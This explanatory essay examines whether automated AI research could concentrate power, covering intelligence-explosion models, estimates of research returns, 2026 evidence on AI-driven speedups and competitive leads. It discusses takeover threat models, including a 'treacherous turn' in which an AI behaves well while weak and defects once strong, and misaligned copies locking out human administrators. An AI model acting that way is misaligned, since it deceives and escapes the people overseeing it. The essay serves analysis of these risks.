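# Automated AI research as a route to concentrated power

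## The older ranking of AI risks and what changed after 2024

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, training and improving other AI systems. A company could tell a model to make the next model cheaper to train, and the model would propose a change to the training code, write it, run the experiment and choose the next one. This would appeal to the company because good human researchers are scarce and can't work around the clock, and it could run as many copies of the model as its chips allowed.

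Since 2025, several researchers have argued that automated AI research could leave a handful of people with power over everybody else. In their scenarios the AI systems work properly and obey their owners, whereas most earlier writing on AI catastrophe assumes that the systems stop obeying.

### Terms

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond human level. It may be fast or slow, and one project or many may lead it. If a single laboratory's systems matched its own engineers in spring and surpassed every scientist by autumn, that would be a fast takeoff led by one project.

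Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2003 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the standard example. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in setting the goals of a superintelligence (an intellect vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field), and the machine turns first the Earth and then stretches of space into paperclip factories. AI takeover means AI systems seizing power for goals of their own, against the will of all humans. For example, thousands of copies of a misaligned model, already at work in ministries and power stations, might one day permanently lock out every human administrator.

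Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as a fraudster using a model to imitate a daughter's voice on a phone call to her parents. Power concentration occurs when a very small group gains control over a state, or the world, that others cannot check. A president whose police, army and civil service ran on obedient AI systems could lose an election and stay in office, because no one would be left whose refusal mattered. Although this could be classed as misuse, the usual defences against misuse keep dangerous abilities away from outsiders, and the people of concern here already have access to them.

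### Why misalignment came first

The older ranking grew out of an idea from the 1960s. I. J. Good (1966), a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Good wrote that humanity would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell us how to control it. His "us" is humanity at large, as if everyone would control the machine together. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it by the end of the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. Nobody did, but how to control such a machine became a research field.

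In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked what an intelligence explosion would depend on. He borrowed a quantity, k, from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For AI, k stands for how much further improvement a system gets by using its last improvement to improve itself again.

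He sketched three cases. If returns are logarithmic, a system that invests w units of work gains log(w), and reinvesting that gain raises the return only to log(w + log(w)). With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the return rises from about 6.908 to 6.915, and the process dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy and no single system matters much. If k is well above 1, the first system to reach that point pulls far ahead of everything else.

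The speed of a feedback loop depends on the delay before each gain feeds back into it. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, meaning that each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more. Its neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to watch it climb and then shut the reactor down, because 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same k alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, the comparable delay is the time it takes to build new chip factories, but a system that improves by rewriting its own software does not have to wait for them. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress that comes from AI systems improving algorithms, without additional chips. Later models measure its strength by the returns to software research.

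Yudkowsky had also argued at length with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one project would get far ahead of the rest. At the local extreme, a few leading projects keep their research secret, their systems differ too much to trade improvements, and a seven-day lead grows until the front-runner can shut down or restrict any competitor. At the global extreme, developers sell their innovations, laggards catch up using knowledge that others paid for, and nobody gets far ahead. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local picture, mostly because he expected very high returns. He reasoned that in that world it matters most that the leading project puts enough effort into "Friendly AI", his name for systems whose goals are good for humans, because the outcome depends on the goals of a single system, whereas among many systems each friendly one helps a little.

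Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) called the winner's position a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary for an online reading group, describes this as a technological and general superiority sufficient for complete world domination. A project that had one might use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He thought a lead of that size could be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, because a project that began its takeoff just behind the leader might still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence.

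The argument that AI capabilities would jump suddenly helps explain why misalignment ranked first. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) divides the book's case into three parts: the alignment problem as the source of the danger, a sudden jump in capabilities, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. Its summary shows that the case depends heavily on the jump. In this argument, only a jump would let one system gain a decisive advantage and deprive developers of the chance to correct its goals by trial and error. The jump also underlies the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops doing so once it is strong, when no rival is powerful enough to restrain it. Misuse such as chatbot-assisted fraud seemed less serious by comparison, and a matter for the police.

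But early writers had also considered the risk from the people in charge. Bostrom named two ways developers might fail to give a superintelligence philanthropic goals. The first was choosing to build it to serve themselves "rather than humanity in general", and the second was making a mistake, as in the paperclip example. In the 2014 book, by Grace's account, he distinguished the group that works on a project from the group that controls it. He also judged that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton, which ranked a human power grab as the lesser risk.

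When a reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, Grace answered that, even if so, it would have been hard for any small group involved to do the same.

### From gradual progress to the arguments of 2025

Doubts about the sudden jump were there from the start. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting section to Grace's summary, observed that small groups with a new technology usually sell or lease it, and that bigger groups overtake them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he called conceivable but unlikely. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reported hearing on several occasions that the picture of one AI exploding all by itself inside one project was very unrealistic.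 (His title gives his reply.)

Events after 2020 seemed to support the doubters. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others released a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and rivals were seldom far behind. Prices also collapsed. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, a million tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and within three years a better model did the same work for about four cents. Cheap, widely available models drew attention to how criminals might use them, and the close race drew attention to companies that might skimp on safety testing to keep up. Adamczewski had already listed misuse, war between great powers and the erosion of human values under competition as arguments that did not depend on a jump. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasted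 the conventional picture of a sudden, decisive catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which the risk builds up over time.

Around the turn of 2025, people began discussing an intelligence explosion again, this time because of AI companies' own plans. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, collected the signs that March. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that his company was beginning to aim beyond human-level AI, at superintelligence. DeepMind was hiring engineers to work on automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already linked automated research to power, suggesting in an essay that AI systems that help make smarter AI systems could give the United States a durable advantage over China. In November 2024 the non-profit METR had published RE-Bench,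 a test of AI research tasks on which models beat human experts when both had two hours and lost to them when both had eight. Hastings-Woodhouse advised caution about the insiders' predictions, since companies gain from hype about their products.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argued that the change might be abrupt. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. As long as AI does only a small share of the world's research, its growth barely affects the total. Once the AI share rivals the human share, total research effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate, and the paper forecasts a century of technological progress in less than ten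 years. This assumes that the trends hold until AI reaches parity with human researchers.

The same paper criticizes what it calls the "all or nothing" view, on which humanity either fails at alignment and permanently loses control, or succeeds and lets aligned AI solve everything else. Its list of remaining problems includes both AI takeover and human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. A month later, Nielsen (2025) went further in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, whether or not any system goes rogue, and that much alignment work speeds progress towards dangerous capabilities. A detailed report on coups carried out with AI also appeared in April 2025. Researchers still disagree about whether human takeover should rank equal to misalignment or below it.

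### The argument in five premises

The case for automated AI research as a route to concentrated power runs as follows.

1. Automated research speeds itself up. Once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, each advance yields better or cheaper AI researchers, and they find the next advance sooner.
2. The speed-up gives one company a large lead. A competitor that starts the same process a few months later finds that the gap has grown in the meantime.
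3. The company uses its strongest systems inside its own walls, unseen. This is internal deployment, and it leaves the few people who direct those systems with exclusive access: capabilities much stronger than regulators, rivals or the public have, or perhaps know about.
4. Control of the systems can be turned into political power. People who seize a state have always needed soldiers and officials to go along with them, and sufficiently capable AI could take the place of both. An illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI in this way is an AI-enabled coup.
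5. This holds even if alignment succeeds. A system that reliably does what its controllers want will also do it when they want to take over, and an unreliable system would make a poor accomplice.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom's argument also rests on the speed-up and the lead, but they focused on the machine's goals, while the newer writers focus on the people who give it instructions. Those people aren't necessarily the company's founders or executives. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expected that large powers might want to take control of the projects involved if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. A government that did so would gain both the systems and the lead.

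## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disagree with I. J. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. A better machine helps with the next improvement, but that improvement may be harder to find, and if the difficulty rises faster than the help, progress slows down. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an existing example of such feedback, in which engineers design computer chips with tools that run on earlier chips. For the first premise to hold, the feedback must be strong enough that each round of improvement makes the next one quicker, even as the easy ideas run out.

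### How strong the feedback has to be

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine whether automated AI research would speed itself up. They imagine a company whose AI systems can do every task in AI research, and assume it gets no new chips from then on. Any further progress has to come from software, which they define broadly as training methods, data, network design and the tools around the network.

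The company would have an enormous workforce from the first day. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips used for training can then run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate hundreds of thousands of copies for a model of early 2025, and many millions within a few years. These copies might work slowly at first. If a system needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand people. But the computing power needed to run them would keep falling. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and that the new workforce might shorten that to a month or two.

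Better software then lets the same chips run more researchers, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. The pace keeps rising only if the first effect outweighs the second. Eth and Davidson give the example of a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month, where the first two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency. After two months, the chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and the four researchers after them need four and a half months to write the next eighteen. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the two researchers write the next three papers in six weeks, the four after them are faster still, and every later doubling happens within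 eight months of the start.

In symbols, let R be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far, and S the amount of useful thinking that the software gets out of the fixed chips. In suitable units, the model is

S = R^r

The exponent r, the returns to software research, is the number of times S doubles when R doubles. With r = 2, doing as much research again as everyone has done so far makes the software four times as good. (An improvement that makes the models cleverer instead of cheaper counts as a doubling if it adds as much useful thinking as running twice as many copies would.)

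To double S, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Once AI does the research, the work done per month is proportional to S, which has just doubled. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as its predecessor. If the first one takes six months, the next few go like this:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months |
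|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | the same length | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 |

With r = 2, the intervals add up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 20 months, however many there are. The software would be a thousand times better shortly before that date and infinitely good on it, which is impossible. At some point the software would approach the limit of what a fixed set of chips can do, r would drop below 1 and progress would slow. Nobody knows where that limit is. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think it is just above the level of human researchers, partly because AI training already looks inefficient compared with human learning. They expect the first fully automated systems to need orders of magnitude more computation to train than a brain uses in growing up.

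A company might gain a great deal in one year even if r is below 1 and progress fizzles. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and the software improves about thirtyfold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think leading systems already improve about this fast, but that rate includes gains from new chips and bigger budgets. In their scenario, the improvement would come without new chips, and in systems that can already replace the researchers who built them.

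### Estimates of r

Automated AI researchers don't exist yet, so estimates of r are based on human researchers. These estimates compare how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

The most relevant figures come from image recognition. The research group Epoch AI compared the efficiency of training image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2022 with the number of researchers in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared a median improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. That gives an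 r of 4, which they advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

They then adjust the numbers twice. Training efficiency leaves out most new abilities and the improvements that companies make after training. Each omission might double r, so they raise their best guess to between 1 and 4. But all the data come from years in which computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress may have come from that growth. They therefore cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the supply of chips is fixed. These adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.4 and the threshold of 1, so whether r exceeds the threshold depends more on their judgement than on Epoch's data.

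In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They put a lot of probability on values above 1, but their ranges also include values below 1. They consider the data on research inputs and outputs very poor and, as their title suggests, would prefer experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency rises when a given result takes less computing. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026. They assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, so the ratio is ln(3) ÷ ln(3), or 1. This result is sensitive to the estimate of efficiency growth. One later estimate they list is tenfold a year, which raises the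 ratio to 2.1. Another, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models, which lowers it to 0.8.

An r just above 1 needn't mean an enormous explosion, because r falls as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled the explosion's overall size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Both figures are guesses informed by a model whose main input is uncertain by a factor of four.

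### The shortage of computing power

Most criticism of the model concerns experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it, usually by training a model, and that takes chips. Automation would add researchers without adding chips, and experiments already use most of the chips available for research, so a million new researchers would find few free. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that never directly shaped a public product.

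How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If it can, a lab with many AI researchers and few chips can still make progress through careful reasoning. If the two are what economists call strong complements, extra researchers add little without more computing power for experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly vary how much staff and computing power each team gets, or at least ask managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

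Eth and Davidson describe several ways automated research could speed up despite limited computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers with time to spare could catch bugs before a run starts, choose experiments better, and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. Some research, such as work on prompts or the tools around a model, needs little computing power.

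The answer that relies on small models is the most doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small scale, 2.5-fold a year against 1.5-fold, so many past discoveries helped mainly in big models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version. If A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further adds nothing. If reality is anything like this, a software explosion would stall until the company bought more chips. OpenAI's success in predicting some of GPT-4's performance from smaller models doesn't rule this out, because predicting how a known method will do at a larger scale is easier than finding a new method that works only at that scale.

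Training time could also slow the process. The main training run of a leading model can take months, and if every generation of AI researchers had to wait that long for the next, doublings every few days would be impossible. Eth and Davidson reply that companies can spend part of each gain on speed. If training becomes thirty times as efficient, a company can make the next run a third as long and still have a tenfold improvement left for a bigger model. They conclude that retraining would delay an explosion more than prevent it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay as one of three quantities that determine how the process behaves, along with the strength of the feedback and the rate at which further progress gets harder. A long delay would give people time to notice what is happening, as the delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor.

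Progress might also accelerate only for a while, because AI helps with some parts of the work and not others. If two processes each use half of a lab's computing and AI eliminates the computing one of them needs, overall efficiency doubles and then stays there until somebody improves the other. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. An acceleration could then show up in mathematics, coding and benchmark scores while abilities that are harder to check lag behind.

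In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects), Nathan Lambert is sceptical that AI research would keep speeding itself up. He agrees that models are becoming central to building other models, and he expects large and destabilizing changes within a few years. But he thinks friction will cancel out the compounding, because repetition and waste grow as a lab adds agents and computing power. He predicts that in hindsight progress will look closer to linear than exponential. He argues from experience and does not estimate how large the losses are. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing informally for METR (2026), reviewed the possible bottlenecks and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

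### How far automation had come by late 2026

Claims about current "recursive self-improvement" are hard to compare because people use the term differently. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, which clearly exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". Sam Altman said on a podcast in the summer of 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity", but that August Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* noted that people were still choosing the research goals, checking the results and overseeing the computing.

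Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead". Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads a task, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. The share also doesn't measure whether the tasks Claude leads get finished sooner.

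OpenAI announced in its September post *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people setting the priorities. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI next aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

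Recent models perform unevenly on tests of research skill. They generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, an improvement on the RE-Bench results of 2024, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

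The largest estimates of how much AI speeds up work come from staff surveys. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about four times in the spring of 2026 and about twelve times in informal polls that October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the last figure very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company to the same degree. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and said that the report's overall argument overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI does all of it.

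Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to check whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain itself. Eth and Davidson's model assumes full automation, so doubling the software doubles the research effort. The effect is smaller while people still do much of the work. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If each point made research about 15% more productive, doubling efficiency would roughly double research effort, and with r at 1 the loop would sustain itself. The index rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 50%.

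So the loop seemed too weak in September 2026, even using a survey figure that the economists think is very likely too high. They also think the loop was getting stronger. The 9% is an average over a period that began when it was doubtful that AI tools helped (a 2025 study found that they slowed experienced programmers down), and the latest models may be worth much more per point.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two months later. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

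The estimate relies mostly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said the drop to 1.4 might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

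METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Staff said that AI was mostly assisting people and had done little fully autonomous research so far. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a competing explanation for at least part of the recent trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to these models, which have improved two to three times as fast as others. But they were already spreading during METR's comparison period, so they explain the acceleration of 2024 and 2025 better than the one after October 2025.

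Anthropic's own estimates had been rising as well. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version of that report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with the model in September), which put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, and adding unreleased models raised that to METR's 1.9. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

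By late 2026, there was fairly good evidence that AI makes AI research faster, at least in one company and on tasks with clear answers. A doubled pace doesn't establish the stronger part of the premise, that the speedup would sustain itself. A large new workforce could double the pace once even with r below 1, and Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout, whereas the model holds it fixed. Nobody has yet tested whether the pace would keep rising without extra chips or people.

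METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that might stop the acceleration over the next twelve months, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It said it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't do much to check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded this in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

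## Whether a faster company would pull far ahead of the rest

McCandlish's defence of the redactions implies that Anthropic knows things that would help its rivals go faster. The second premise of the argument is that a company with that kind of advantage would pull far ahead. Its lead in capability could be large even if its lead in time were only weeks.

### Calendar lead and capability gap

The calendar lead is how long ago the leader was where its rival is now. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than its rival's today. As long as both companies improve at the same steady pace, you can work out either one from the other, but not once the pace changes.

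Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival. Measured in months of progress at the pace before automation, the capability gap is also three months. The leader then automates its research and progresses ten times as fast. The rival continues at the old pace and takes three months to reach the level at which the leader automated, then automates too. By that time the leader has made 3 × 10 = 30 months of old-pace progress. The capability gap has grown from 3 months to 30, but the leader is still three months ahead in calendar time.

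What happens next depends on how the pace changes after automation. The table assumes that the rival follows the leader's path exactly, three months late. In all three cases, each company starts moving at ten times the old pace on the day it automates. That pace then stays the same in the steady case, doubles every three months in the rising case (10, 20, 40), and halves every three months in the slowing case (10, 5, 2.5).

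| Months since the leader automated | Gap if the pace is steady | Gap if the pace keeps rising | Gap if the pace slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| 9 | 30 | 120 | 7.5 |

All the gaps are in months of old-pace progress, and the calendar lead is three months in every cell. The gap is simply whatever the leader achieved in the last three months:

capability gap = calendar lead × leader's average pace over that period

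If r, the returns to software research, is well above 1, the gap between the leader and its rival grows, as in the rising case. As software nears its limits, the leader's progress slows and the rival catches up, so even a very large gap might be temporary. The rival reaches the leader's final level about three months after the leader does.

The example also assumes that only the leader speeds up. If it instead sold the rival access to its AI researchers from the first day, both companies would move ten times as fast. The gap would stay at three months of progress at the old pace, which the rival would now cover in nine days. So faster research can widen the capability gap or shorten the lead in calendar time, depending on whether the rival has it too.

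A lead that consists of secrets has the same problem. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, rivals rediscover a secret ten times sooner, and the leader needs ten times as many secrets to stay three months ahead. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could get a decisive strategic advantage even in a "soft takeoff", which he describes as roughly the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He later decided that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed" and replaced it with an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

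### What could lengthen or shorten a lead

A leading company can protect its advantage by withholding its best models. Selling access to them would bring in money, but it would also speed up rivals' research and let rivals train their own models on the models' answers. A company that expected its lead to grow might give up some of those sales, or sell a weaker model and keep the strongest for research.

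Rising costs keep newcomers out. The forecasting firm FutureSearch forecast how much computing power and capital six new AI labs would each have when they first had a leading model. The highest median forecast for computing power was about one gigawatt, a tenth of the scale that OpenAI's Stargate data centres are heading towards. The highest forecast for capital was about a tenth of OpenAI's latest funding round. These costs protect the leader from startups more than from Google or another established company that can also afford gigawatts of computing power.

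The leader could also spend its profits on chips. Once AI does the research, more chips mean more AI researchers and more experiments, so the company with the best software has good reason to outbid the rest for them. But a rival that already owns more chips could overtake it. If the rival in the example moves at twenty times the old pace after automating, and the leader stays at ten times, the 30-month gap closes in three months.

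A government might centralise development by merging its country's projects or taking one over. That would pool the chips and remove the nearest competitors. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. A single American project would lead its closest rival by perhaps seven months. If research ran at ten times the old pace, the project would make as much progress in those seven months as used to take 70, or nearly six years.

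Other pressures would shorten a lead. In the view Kokotajlo was arguing against, technology spreads between projects through trade and theft, and coalitions form to counter whoever is ahead.

A rival gains more from stealing the leader's model as the gap between them grows. If a spy copies the model three months after automation, the rival gains 30 months of progress in a day. Theft might also become harder, because a laboratory staffed mostly by AI has fewer people to bribe, and the leader's systems may be better at guarding a network than the rival's are at breaking into it. But the leader would still have to stop every attempt, because a single success would give the rival the model.

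Published research spreads ideas between companies, and employees take unpublished ones with them when they change jobs. Axios reported in August 2026 that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several top researchers to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, had recently gone to OpenAI to lead its work on recursive self-improvement. Such researchers know which methods worked and which were a waste of time. After automation, they might know less about the newest methods, because AI systems would have invented them and perhaps no human would have studied them in detail. Staff moves would then do less to help other companies catch up, just as the gap was widening.

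A pause shortens the leader's calendar lead by one day for every day it lasts, unless its rivals pause too. If the leader in the example paused for three months at the moment of automation to check its systems for misalignment, the rival would catch up before the leader resumed.

### The record so far

Epoch AI used its capabilities index to work out which model led on each day since March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of leader by June 2026. After GPT-4, the median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets this as a sign of much fiercer competition, with smaller, more frequent jumps.

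Companies stay ahead for longer than models do, because a company can replace its own leading model with a better one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, which kept OpenAI in first place for 194 days in a row. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it was Anthropic's first time at the top in over a year.

Some of the changes of leader are also too small to mean much. Fable 5 took the lead by one point, with 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. But in the scores behind Epoch AI's history of leaders, which shift a little whenever Epoch adds benchmarks, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.3 to 161.0 and Fable 5 never led. Each of these scores has an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. Epoch says several of the leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes were counted.

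Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also only months behind the leading models. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, compared with three from 2023 to October 2025. It rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the leading model. These figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and because the leading companies don't always release their best models. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

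Companies' leads have been short in calendar time, which is a problem for anyone who expects a company to keep its methods secret for years. The argument for a large capability gap doesn't depend on such long secrecy, though. If research runs ten times faster, even a seven-week lead amounts to 70 weeks of progress at the old pace, or about 16 months.

The record comes from a period when no company had sped up much on its own. Companies sold similar AI tools to the public, so rivals could use them too. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was a doubled pace. If Anthropic had reached that pace three months before everyone else, a three-month lead would have grown to six months. Its models gained roughly a point a month on the index between early 2025 and mid-2026, so the extra three months would have added about three points, well within the uncertainty of a single score. A model that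 a company kept to itself wouldn't appear on the index until somebody published enough results for it.

### From better software to power in the world

A company with far better software still has to turn it into money, machines or weapons before it can dominate anyone. How long that takes depends on which other parts of the AI industry must grow with it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops.

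The software loop is the feedback behind a software intelligence explosion, and its main delay is training a new leading model, which takes roughly three months. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Factories then have to adopt the better designs and produce a stock of new chips, which takes many months. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, doing everything from mining the raw materials to running the finished plant, and each new factory takes years.

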